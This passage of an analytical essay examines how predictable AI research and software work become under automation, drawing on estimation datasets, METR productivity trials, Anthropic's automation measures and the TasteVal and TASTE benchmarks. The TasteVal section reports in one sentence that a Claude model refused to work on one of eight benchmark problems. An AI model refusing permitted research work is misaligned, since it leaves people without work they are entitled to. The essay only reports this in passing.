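Meir and colleagues' work with language models shows both the benefit and the limit of switching between problems. The usual method is to attempt each problem until it is solved. A single very hard problem can then use up the entire budget, and when the power-law exponent is below 1, as it often is, the average number of attempts per problem is infinite. Their alternative is to try each problem once, then return to the unsolved ones in the next round. If new problems never run out, this makes the average number of attempts per solved problem finite. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, the method solved the same share of problems with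 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. But given enough attempts, both methods solve the same problems. Because switching only postpones the hard ones, it greatly helps a lab that wants as many improvements as possible from its budget, but not one that needs a particular problem solved.

### Adding up many projects

A lab's total output may be predictable even if single tasks remain erratic. Independent delays partly cancel out, as they did for the hundred hand-built integrations. If n similar, independent projects each have a relative spread of c, their total has a relative spread of c/√n. For a hundred projects with a relative spread of 1.6 each, the total has a relative spread of 0.16.

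This weakens the eleven-task example considerably. For a lab with 100 such projects, making the routine tasks ten times faster raises the relative spread of the total only from 0.09 to 0.16. The lab could also use the time it saves to do more projects. Each one now takes 11.3 days on average instead of 20.7, so the lab can complete about 183 in the time that 100 used to take. The relative spread of their total is 0.12. That is still higher than the 0.09 before automation, but few people would notice the difference in a forecast of anything as complicated as AI research.

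Averaging of this kind is one reason to extrapolate capability indices, which combine many test scores into one number. If an index rises because of hundreds of separate improvements, a forecaster might predict it well by extending the trend of the past few years, even without knowing when any one improvement will arrive or whether a given experiment will take a day or two months.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but that it does badly on tasks AI cannot yet do at all. As an example, Erdil reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do at the time. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, all prominent by 2025. A forecaster in 2016 could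 have extrapolated every line of the table correctly and still missed all four. Averaging smooths the total of many known efforts, but it doesn't help predict when a new kind of ability will be added.

### When the total is no smoother than its parts

The relative spread of the total falls in proportion to 1/√n only if each project has a finite variance, and if that variance is very large, it takes many projects to make the total predictable. A lognormal project with σ = 2 has a relative spread of 7.3, so a lab would need about 2,000 of them, instead of 100, to bring the relative spread of the total down to 0.16.

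The value of research results may be at least that uneven. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10% of innovations in their samples took between 48% and 93% of the total returns. They conclude that even a large portfolio of projects cannot average away most of the remaining variability. The width of their range matters here. If the returns were lognormal, a top-tenth share of 48% would mean that their logarithm had a standard deviation of about 1.2, and a share of 93% would mean about 2.8. A hundred projects would have a combined relative spread of about 0.19 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. So the same averaging argument is nearly right at one end of the range and useless at the other. (These are financial returns, and a technique that makes its inventor rich does not necessarily do as much for AI capabilities.)

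Projects of very different sizes cause a similar problem. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) argued that the ups and downs of single companies don't cancel out across an economy if a few companies are large enough. The 100 largest US firms appear to account for about a third of the variation in output growth. Suppose one of a lab's 100 projects is expected to produce half of its total progress and the other 99 share the rest equally. If each has a relative spread of 1.6, the total has a relative spread of 0.8, which is five times as much as with 100 equal projects and about the same as with four equal projects. How far this applies to AI depends on whether progress comes mostly from a few large innovations.

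Independence is harder to check than size, because projects can look unrelated until something delays them all. If every pair of projects has a correlation of ρ, n projects average out only as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick use this old formula from survey statistics to calculate how many independent attempts a large number of AI answers is equivalent to. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred projects are equivalent to only about nine independent ones, and their combined relative spread is 0.53 instead of the 0.16 it would be if they were independent. Adding another thousand projects would barely reduce the relative spread, which cannot fall below 0.51.

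A shortage of chips could produce a correlation like that, and so could automation. A hundred human teams have different habits and blind spots, but if agents built on one AI model do the work in a hundred projects, a weakness in that model can slow every project at once, and a better model can speed them all up in the same week. Using different models may not solve the problem. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine AI models acting as judges. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only about two independent judges. Automation might therefore increase the number of projects while making their total harder to predict.

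Finally, each project has to contribute to the lab's progress separately. If a lab is working on 100 separate improvements and one gets stuck, it loses about 1% of its expected progress until somebody fixes the problem. But if each improvement depends on the one before, a stuck project holds up everything after it. Long and short steps still average out over a long chain, but the lab's progress in any few months depends on which step it has reached.

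The problem is worse when the next stage can't begin until several pieces of work are ready. Suppose ten teams each work on a task with a median of 5 days and σ = 1.2, and the next stage needs all ten results. The average of the ten durations is fairly predictable, but the start date depends on the slowest task, which has a median of 30 days and a 95th percentile of 109. The lab could assign several agents to each task, but as in the earlier table, this wouldn't remove any delay that comes from the task itself.

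## What software project records show

The σ values in the eleven-task example were invented, but real ones can be calculated from the records of some companies, which log how long each task was expected to take and how long it took. If automation makes the remaining work less predictable, novel tasks should have a higher σ than routine ones, estimates should have become less accurate over the decades as tools improved, and developers who use AI should miss their estimates by more than developers who don't.

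### How estimates err

Bernhardsson tested the lognormal model on a public set of estimated and actual times. The median blowup factor (actual time divided by estimated time) was exactly 1, but the mean was 1.81. Very early and very late finishes were both too common for the model, so Bernhardsson let σ vary from task to task. This produces a Student's t-distribution, a bell-like curve with heavier tails. In this fit, one task in 100 takes at least 32 times its estimate, one in 10,000 takes at least 55 million times its estimate, and the mean blowup factor is infinite.

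The infinite mean deserves little weight because it comes from the choice of curve. On a logarithmic scale, the tails of a t-distribution thin out too slowly to offset the exponential growth of the blowup factor, so the mean is infinite whatever the data. The 55 million is an extrapolation too, since it implies that a task estimated at one day would take 150,000 years. Bernhardsson loosely interprets it to mean that some tasks are essentially impossible. The curve is also symmetric, so tasks that finished extremely early make the tail of late tasks heavier.

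The code behind the fit, *software estimation*, loads the records of Software in Partnership (SiP), a company that built insurance systems. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) explains how the company collected them. Between 2004 and 2014, 22 developers estimated 10,266 tasks. SiP's software locked each estimate once the client approved it, and the developers entered their hours at the end of each day. In about 86% of cases, the same person made the estimate and did the work.

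Bernhardsson used only tasks with estimates above seven hours, because of a spike at exactly seven, the length of SiP's working day. The code may also have distorted the result in two ways. The file has one row per developer, so the code counts a task with three developers three times. It also includes about 2,000 tasks that SiP had cancelled or not finished, some of which would look as if they had finished very early.

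Derek Jones, the pair's data analyst, analyzed the remaining 8,252 tasks in a 2022 post on the blog Shape of Code. Developers underestimated 30% of them, overestimated 33% and got 37% exactly right. The share of exact estimates is suspiciously high for work measured in hours, and rounding probably explains part of it. About two-thirds of tasks came within a factor of two of the estimate and 95% within a factor of four, which implies a σ of about 0.7.

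*The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes 61,817 tasks from 45 projects, five of them safety critical. Jones made the same calculation for these records and found larger errors, with a σ of about 1.05, close to the σ of 1 in the single developer's records from *Task estimation*. Jones concludes in a survey of the field, *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (Shape of Code, 2024), that almost all the datasets of short in-house tasks resemble SiP's, with 68% of estimates within a factor of two.

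In the SiP records, σ also appears to be larger for novel work than for routine work. Tasks estimated at 1 hour took 1.36 hours on average, with a geometric mean of 1.1 hours. Tasks estimated at 100 hours took 63 hours on average, with a geometric mean of 38 hours. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the ordinary mean to the geometric mean is e^(σ²/2), so σ is about 0.65 for the short tasks and 1.0 for the long ones. Cullum, who ran SiP, explains that the short tasks were mostly familiar work that plugged into the company's existing framework, while the long ones tended to be large pieces of new functionality "with unknowns".

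The table assumes that the median estimate is right and that blowup factors are lognormal.

| Records | σ | Mean blowup factor | Over 2x the estimate | Over 4x the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiP, 1-hour estimates | 0.65 | 1.24 | 14% | 2% |
| SiP, all finished tasks | 0.7 | 1.28 | 16% | 2% |
| SiP, 100-hour estimates | 1.0 | 1.65 | 24% | 8% |
| CESAW, all tasks | 1.05 | 1.74 | 25% | 9% |

The gap between 0.65 and 1.0 is much smaller than the one between 0.3 and 1.2 in the eleven-task example, but it has a similar effect. With ten routine tasks at σ = 0.65 and a novel one at σ = 1.0, making the routine tasks ten times faster raises the project's relative spread from 0.54 to 1.14. However, longer tasks at SiP also tended to be more novel, and some were only roughly estimated because the client had approved them before anyone analyzed the work. Part of the higher σ may therefore reflect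 how little effort went into the estimates.

A much larger collection could separate the two. The SEA Data Warehouse, which the Software Excellence Alliance released in spring 2026, contains 679,904 tasks from 1,211 projects, according to *Detailed management data on 1,211 software projects* (2026). It is roughly ten times the size of CESAW. The records predate AI coding tools and list each task's estimate, actual time and phase of development, so someone could calculate σ separately for design, coding and testing. Jones's first two posts on the collection cover project size and working patterns instead.

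In those posts, projects that needed the same number of working hours differed about tenfold in how many days they took from the first task to the last. Some of that difference comes from staffing, and some may come from gaps in the records. In Shape of Code's *Number of projects worked on concurrently*, the people in the collection logged an average of only 3.2 hours a day, presumably because they spent the rest of their working time on projects the collection leaves out. Even so, a low σ for hours of work does not guarantee a predictable delivery date.

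Developers also tend to underestimate how uncertain their estimates are. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) reviews strong evidence that the minimum–maximum ranges software professionals give are too narrow. Jørgensen recommends basing the range on past estimation errors, which a team can do only for kinds of work it has done before.

### Whole projects

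A research program takes much longer than a task of a few hours. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares actual with estimated cost for 4,677 of the 5,392 information technology projects in its dataset, all completed between 2002 and 2014. The median ratio was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. These are almost the same as the figures from Bernhardsson's data, which cover hours spent on tasks at one company rather than the cost of whole projects. In the worst case, a small customization job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

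The largest overruns followed a power law, which has a heavier tail than a lognormal distribution. Above twice the budget, the chance that a project costs more than x times its budget is proportional to x^(−1.3). About one in eight of the projects that cost more than double their budget would therefore cost more than ten times their budget, compared with one in 23 under a lognormal with σ = 1. With this exponent the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the 1/√n rule for averaging over many projects no longer applies.

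Schedules were less erratic than costs, as they were for Marshall and Meckling's weapons programs. For the 962 projects with usable dates, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the chance of a project taking more than x times as long as planned falls roughly as x^(−2.3) when x is large. At that rate, only about one in 40 of the projects that took more than twice their planned time would take more than ten times their planned time, and the variance of the delays is finite. Forecasts of AI progress are about time, so the schedule figures are more relevant than the cost figures, although they come from a much smaller sample.

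If delays on separate tasks were independent, projects would be far more predictable than they are. A hundred equal tasks with σ = 1 would have a combined relative spread of 0.13. The cost ratios in the project data have a standard deviation of 8.5 around a mean of 1.8, a relative spread of 4.7, so something must be making many parts of a project go wrong together.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the parts of an IT system depend on one another. They simulated a system of 300 components in which one component, chosen at random, overran its cost and passed the same overrun on to every component connected to it, which passed it on in turn. About half the components had no connections, but one was linked to 75 others and another to 25. Across 5,000 runs, total costs had a power-law tail similar to that of real projects, even though the initial overruns were spread evenly over their range.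 The simulation shows that dependence can produce such a tail, but it doesn't establish that dependence produced the real one, because it allowed a single component to overrun by up to 280 times and passed on every overrun at full size. If dependence did produce the real tail, automating the unconnected components would make a project cheaper but barely change the worst overruns.

The true figures may be worse. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached shared their data, and those firms probably controlled their projects better than the rest. The data also leave out abandoned projects, which makes companies' projects look more punctual than they would if every project were counted. Bernhardsson's rule for giving up has the same effect.

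### Decades of better tools

Programmers in 2014 had far better tools than programmers in 1984. They could download code libraries for common jobs, and they had programs that tested and installed their software automatically. If these tools removed mostly routine work, overruns should have grown noticeably, as in the eleven-task example. There, a manager who always promised the median time would have seen average overruns of about 30% before the routine tasks became ten times faster, and almost 90% afterwards.

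Surveys of real software projects found little change in cost overruns. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, list a median overrun of 34% in a 1984 study and average overruns of 33% in studies from 1988 and 1992. In 2014, Jørgensen put the average overrun at about 30% and judged that estimates had hardly become more or less accurate since the 1980s. The one well-known exception is the consultancy Standish Group, which reported an average overrun of 89% in 1994 and great improvement afterwards. Jørgensen thinks the 1994 sample contained too many problem projects and later samples were more representative.

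Flyvbjerg and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty of comparing surveys by using the same measure, actual cost divided by estimated cost, for all their projects, which came from company records and US government files. They found no significant trend in cost overruns over the 13 years (p = 0.737). For *Performance of Poorly Performing Organizations Has Declined Even Further*, the consultancy Cutter instead asked companies how their ability to estimate had changed over the previous three years. Some 58% saw no change, up from 43% in 2002, and 37% thought it had improved, down from 51%. Cutter's analyst wondered whether skills were leveling out or projects were becoming harder to estimate.

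The surveys are consistent with both of those explanations, which is the main weakness of using history as a test. Hannay's *Better Software Effort Estimation* adapts a model from general forecasting research in which the correlation between estimates and outcomes is approximately a product of five factors. These are how predictable the work is for someone who knows all the facts, how accurately the records capture those facts, how well the estimator takes them in, how consistently the estimator uses them, and how closely the estimator's idea of the work matches reality. If predictability fell from 0.9 to 0.8 while the match with reality rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the product would stay the same, and a survey would show no change.

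But estimators would have had to improve at just the right rate for decades, and there is little sign that they did. Hannay cites evidence that feedback on past performance does not by itself cure overoptimism or make estimates more consistent. In datasets of individual tasks, Jones finds no improvement with practice. Cullum, however, thought that SiP's developers became more accurate during the first five years, when the company was building most of its product. After that, they learned to add 5–20% to their estimates because clients minded a late delivery much more than an early one.

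Padding like SiP's is a problem for the test because the average overrun measures σ only if people aim for the median. A company whose work became less predictable could keep its average overrun at 30% by promising later dates. Competition can increase overruns instead. Jørgensen reports that underestimates are especially common when companies bid for contracts, since clients tend to choose the bidder who has underestimated the most, and that in-house projects show no such tendency. A survey with more in-house projects would therefore find smaller overruns even if the work was just as unpredictable.

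Project size also complicates the comparison. In a Dutch survey that Moløkken and Jørgensen review, 28% of all projects exceeded their estimates by at least 10%, compared with 55% of those that took more than 200 person-months. Better tools let companies attempt larger systems, which would make estimates look worse over time, but many companies also learned to split their work into short projects, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody has the data to remove both effects from the comparison. Some studies also find no link with size, including the 1984 survey, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found similar tails for small, medium and large budgets. Record keeping changed too. According to QSM's 45-year review of software development trends, few companies in the early 1980s followed the standards needed for rigorous data.

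Tasks may also grow to fill the time that tools save. Jones notes that developers like to estimate in round numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 7 hours, and suspects that AI will lead them to put more functionality into a task instead of lowering the estimate. If earlier tools had the same effect, a one-day task in 2014 contained much more software than a one-day task in 1984 but was about as hard to estimate. The automation argument applies to a fixed project with its routine work removed, but real teams pick new projects.

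Together, the surveys make it unlikely that σ rose as much as the example predicts, since an average overrun of 90% would have been hard to miss. A smaller rise could easily go undetected in them.

### Tasks with and without a language model

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Task implementation time with/without LLM access*, which Jones published on 29 November 2026. It analyses records from Kultrix, a small product studio in Lviv, Ukraine. The records cover 4,271 tasks between March 2025 and October 2026 and show whether the person doing each task had access to a large language model (LLM). The studio adopted each new model version during this period, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 5.5. Jones knew of no earlier measurements of this kind.

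Tasks took 5.6 hours on average, and those with LLM access took about half an hour (9%) less than those without. Jones's regression controlled for the project and the type of work, and compared tasks done while the same models were available. It excluded tasks from before 17 June 2025, when the staff were still getting used to logging their time. Some people with access may not have used the LLM, so Jones concludes that the saving from actual use was greater than 9%.

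This saving is too small to test the eleven-task example, in which routine work became ten times faster. But Kultrix's records also contain estimates, which were much closer to the actual times than SiP's were. Jones writes that the plot of estimated against actual times does not look like other data on short tasks. If AI had already made the work at Kultrix hard to predict, its estimates should have been worse than those of SiP, which stopped recording in 2014.

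Oleksandr Padura, who runs the studio, credits the work it does before estimating. Its developers use a coding agent to build a clickable prototype, and the client tries it and corrects any misunderstandings before the real work begins. Willison and others recommend this, and Kultrix is the first company whose records suggest that it helps. We can't tell from the records how much uncertainty the prototype removed and how much it only moved to an earlier stage. If a client takes three rounds of prototypes to decide what to build, the later estimates may all be accurate even though nobody could have predicted the delivery date at the start.

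SiP and Kultrix are different companies with different clients and products, and their records are a decade apart, so Kultrix might have estimated just as well without AI. The two companies may also log time differently. Kultrix's most common logged times cluster at round numbers, with a peak at eight hours, a full working day, and since the end of July 2026 most have been above seven hours. If staff log a day for any task they planned to finish in a day, their estimates will look more accurate than they were.

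Comparing tasks within Kultrix avoids some of these problems, but the studio did not assign LLM access at random. Half of the tasks with access were software development, compared with a third of those without it. Meetings and miscellaneous work made up 12% of tasks with access and 32% of those without. Jones adjusted for the type of work but couldn't adjust for who did it, because the studio gave each person a new anonymous number in every project. A 2020 post on Shape of Code reports that differences of 25% between two estimators are common and that some pairs differ by a factor of two.

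Testing whether AI makes work less predictable requires comparing σ for tasks with LLM access to σ for tasks without it. Jones reports the difference in average time but not the difference in σ. An analyst could calculate the latter from the public data, which include each task's estimate, logged time, project, type of work and LLM availability. With about 2,000 tasks in each group, the sample is large enough to detect a difference in σ of about 5%, if the errors are roughly lognormal. An analyst could also compare tasks by the same person within a single project, because each person's anonymous number stays the same within a project.

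A higher σ with access would support the claim that the work AI leaves is less predictable, though without random assignment the difference might arise only because people used the LLM for unfamiliar tasks. An equal or lower σ would count against the claim, at least for tasks that take no more than a day. But the comparison would miss any benefit from the prototypes. If a prototype improves every estimate in a project, it helps tasks with and without LLM access equally, so the two groups could have the same σ even though AI had made the whole project more predictable.

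It may not be possible to collect such data again, because more than 80% of Kultrix's tasks now have LLM access and Jones expects that future records will rarely include a group without it.

### Randomized trials

METR, the nonprofit where Kwa works, did assign AI at random. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

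The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, it increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even after the trial, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, as economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, but the forecasting error is still instructive. The developers expected tasks with AI to take 0.76 times as long as tasks without it. The tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so the developers were wrong by a factor of about 1.6. The machine learning researchers were wrong by a factor of 1.9. These errors concern the average effect of AI over all the tasks. A developer who planned a year of work around the expected saving would have taken about 1.6 times as long as planned, however many tasks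 the year contained.

The trial could also provide a randomized test of σ. Before the coin flip, each developer forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. METR has published the data, so an analyst could calculate how widely actual times scattered around the forecasts in each group. With only about 120 tasks per group, the ratio of the two σ values would be uncertain by nearly a fifth in either direction. The developers also had to break up any task they expected to take more than two hours, so the data leave out the long, open-ended work that the argument is mostly about.

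METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but in February 2026 it judged the results unreliable. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

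By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some could no longer say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

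METR concludes that the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. If developers withheld the tasks on which AI saved the most time, the remaining tasks would make its effect look smaller and more uniform than it was, which would also bias a calculation of σ. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving every developer the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the ones that AI does best, but someone would have to define them in advance, which is hardest for open-ended work.

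## What work is left in AI research

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about which parts of their work AI would take over first. All eight expected that over the next five years AI would mostly take over implementation, such as coding and debugging, while people would still form hypotheses and analyze results. They disagreed about how much difference this would make. The two most optimistic described changes that would automate at least half of their current work, while another participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

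Owen sorted AI researchers' tasks by how easily AI could do them. The easier tasks included writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs. The harder ones included analyzing results and high-level planning, although such planning takes up relatively little of a researcher's time. Opinions differed on how easily AI could plan experiments in detail or make large systems run efficiently.

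This order only partly supports the argument that automation removes predictable work. Monitoring a training run is often repetitive, while coming up with a good idea can't be scheduled. But the easier group also includes debugging, which Fowler considered impossible to schedule. One reason it is there is that people can easily check whether a fix worked, so it matters less if AI sometimes fails. A task that is easy to check can still take anywhere from ten minutes to a week. If AI takes over whatever is easy to check, it will remove some unpredictable work along with the routine work.

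### What AI has taken over

Forecasters need a list of the tasks in AI research before they can tell how much of it AI has taken over. Epoch AI, the research group that also published Owen's interviews, proposes one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 US occupations into tasks, but it describes computer scientists' tasks too vaguely to help much. Epoch's list divides AI research into six categories and over sixty tasks. One category includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping models available to customers. Epoch tried to split any task whose parts AI would plausibly automate at very different times.

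Epoch also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. At level 3, AI collaborates by doing large pieces of the task while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, AI leads by completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, AI works with little or no human involvement. Epoch admits that its ratings are quite subjective.

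Anthropic has applied this scale to its own research, which is useful because benchmark scores may not reflect how much companies automate (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three measures for the public to follow. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, the figure behind the Reuters headline *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

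*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Anthropic found no work that Claude did fully autonomously, but over 90% was at level 3 or above. Claude led 26% of the work, so about two-thirds was at level 3, where people still make the decisions.

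The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how much people's working days changed. A task counts only once it reaches level 4, so if many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all past it. Claude was also rating its own share of the work. Written records probably capture coding better than decisions made in conversation, so the sample may underrepresent the work that is hardest to automate. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

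The measure also doesn't show whether AI took the predictable tasks, because it covers who does the work but not how long the work takes or how often it goes wrong.

### Cheap and expensive checks

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offers a better guide to which tasks AI takes over, based on how easily someone can check the result. AI can easily check its work on some tasks as it goes, for example by running tests on a program. An AI company can grade the finished result of other tasks, and so train AI on them, but AI has trouble telling partway through whether its approach is working. The remaining tasks are hard even for the company to grade. Greenblatt thinks AI performance drops most once AI can no longer check its own work.

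When a task is easy to check, AI can correct its own mistakes, and the company can also train it on thousands of similar tasks. In March 2026 Greenblatt estimated that AI could do software tasks about 20 times as long as those it could do in METR's test suite, provided they were easy to check and needed few new ideas. Length here means how long a skilled person would take. Greenblatt had expected them to be about 4 times as long. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, AI could handle only a half to a third of the METR length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this pattern, since the three measures on which it finds faster progress mostly concern programming and mathematics.

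According to Greenblatt, little AI research is easy to check. The exceptions include writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, building well-defined internal tools, and testing different prompts against a good, cheap benchmark. Most research at AI companies either needs expensive experiments to check or takes judgment to set up and interpret. Even a change meant to make a full-scale training run more efficient is hard to check, because the lab has to run expensive experiments to find out whether it did any harm.

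The table sorts some typical tasks by how easy they are to check and how predictable they are. Neither Owen nor Epoch timed any tasks, so the predictability column is a judgment based on what each task involves.

| Task | Predictable duration? | Cheap to check? | Owen's 2024 grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding an experiment from an exact specification | Mostly | Yes | Easier to automate |
| Monitoring a training run | Yes, unless the run fails | Usually | Easier to automate |
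| Debugging | No | Usually | Easier to automate |
| Making a full-scale training run more efficient | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Explaining an odd result | No | No | Harder to automate |
| Choosing a research direction | No | No | Harder to automate |

The tasks that are easy to check are mostly the predictable ones, but debugging is an important exception because it is easy to check and hard to predict. It could account for much of the uncertainty in an ordinary software project, and AI is taking it over. The tasks at the bottom of the table are unpredictable and hard to check, so they are the most likely to remain.

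### Experiments that run on time

Some of the remaining work is very predictable. A lab decides how much computation a training run will use and knows roughly how fast its chips are, so it can usually predict the finishing date before the run starts. AI agents that write the code faster do not shorten the run. As in the earlier example of a ten-day run, this fixed waiting time keeps a project's relative spread down.

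An experiment can finish on time and still fail to produce the improvement the team needs. Suppose each experiment takes exactly two days and has a one-in-five chance of success. The team will need 5 experiments on average, with a standard deviation of √0.8/0.2, or about 4.5. That is an average of 10 days with a standard deviation of 8.9 days, so the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the average) is 0.89. In general, if each experiment succeeds with probability p, the relative spread is √(1 − p). When p is small, the relative spread is close to 1, even though the length of each experiment is fixed.

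The spread is even greater when nobody knows p. Suppose half of all research directions offer a one-in-two chance of success per experiment, the other half offer one in twenty, and the team cannot tell them apart. A search then takes 22 days on average, with a standard deviation of 33 days and a relative spread of 1.5. A team that could always recognize the better directions would need 4 days on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 days and a relative spread of 0.71. Good research taste would therefore make research faster and more predictable. If AI acquires it, the remaining work could become more predictable even if it gets no easier to check.

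### Designing experiments

AI is already good at part of research taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight open-ended problems on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and kept the details secret so that no model could train on them. The model under test only decides which experiments to run. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall.

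Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best expert attempt on each problem became the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model reached the same score in 20 hours, the model had a compute multiplier of 2.

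Claude Opus 5.5 had an average compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. It refused to work on one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changes the result. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Owen's interviewees had disagreed about whether AI could plan experiments in detail, but on problems like these AI now does so more efficiently than the experts.

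The same models' final scores have improved much more slowly. Performance with the full 40 hours has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear sign of acceleration. Models are reaching expert results in less and less time, but their progress beyond those results is much slower.

The models also rely on known methods. An AI judge with web access examined 540 of their official submissions and found no newly invented components. It found none in the experts' submissions either, and classed 72% of those as combinations of published techniques. TasteVal therefore offers no evidence that people are better than the models at having new ideas, at least within 40 hours of chip time. It does not test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving, because Jaffe and Sherburn supply the problems.

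Benchmark problems also supply a clear score, whereas in ordinary research people usually have to devise their own measure of progress. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems in which the models could not see the score or how they would be graded. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison favors the experts, who could see their scores. Still, the results suggest that losing the score cuts AI's efficiency by about half, which a few more months of progress at the recent rate would make up.

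### Judging proposals

AI has done much worse at judging research that nobody has carried out yet. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other and felt strongly confident after the discussion. AI has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

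Researchers from outside that discussion would pick the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 barely did better than guessing, and no other model clearly did. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

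Claude Opus 5 took part in both benchmarks, so differences between the models tested cannot fully explain the contrast with TasteVal. It roughly matched the best experts on the four TasteVal problems with a visible score but did no better than chance on TASTE. It may have struggled on TASTE because it got no feedback. A model that starts with a bad idea in TasteVal sees a poor result within hours and can try something else, whereas in TASTE it makes one judgment and never learns whether it was right. The lack of feedback seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since hiding the score in TasteVal halved Opus 5's efficiency but did not reduce it to guesswork. However, even without a score in TasteVal, Opus 5 could run experiments and build its own tests from public data, while TASTE gave it nothing to try out.

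The two benchmarks also measure success differently. TasteVal scores what a model's experiments achieve. TASTE scores agreement with a researcher's opinion, so an AI with excellent but unusual taste would do badly on it. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is not, and taste in safety research from taste in work on AI capabilities. A model could have good taste in one of these kinds of research and poor taste in another.

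Some of the errors look fixable. The researchers were told not to give much weight to the question a proposal answered, but models tended to favor whichever proposal answered its question more directly. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Some models' choices also depended on which proposal came first.

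The researchers had trouble too. Before their discussions, they agreed with one another on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than if they had tossed coins. Some had simply misread a proposal, but others disagreed about whether a technique would work. The 77% figure applies only to pairs in which one researcher felt confident and saw a large difference. If experienced researchers often cannot agree on which project is more promising, they probably cannot predict very well which one will succeed or how long it will take. (One model wrote all the proposals, so many may have been about equally good, and then disagreement would matter less.)

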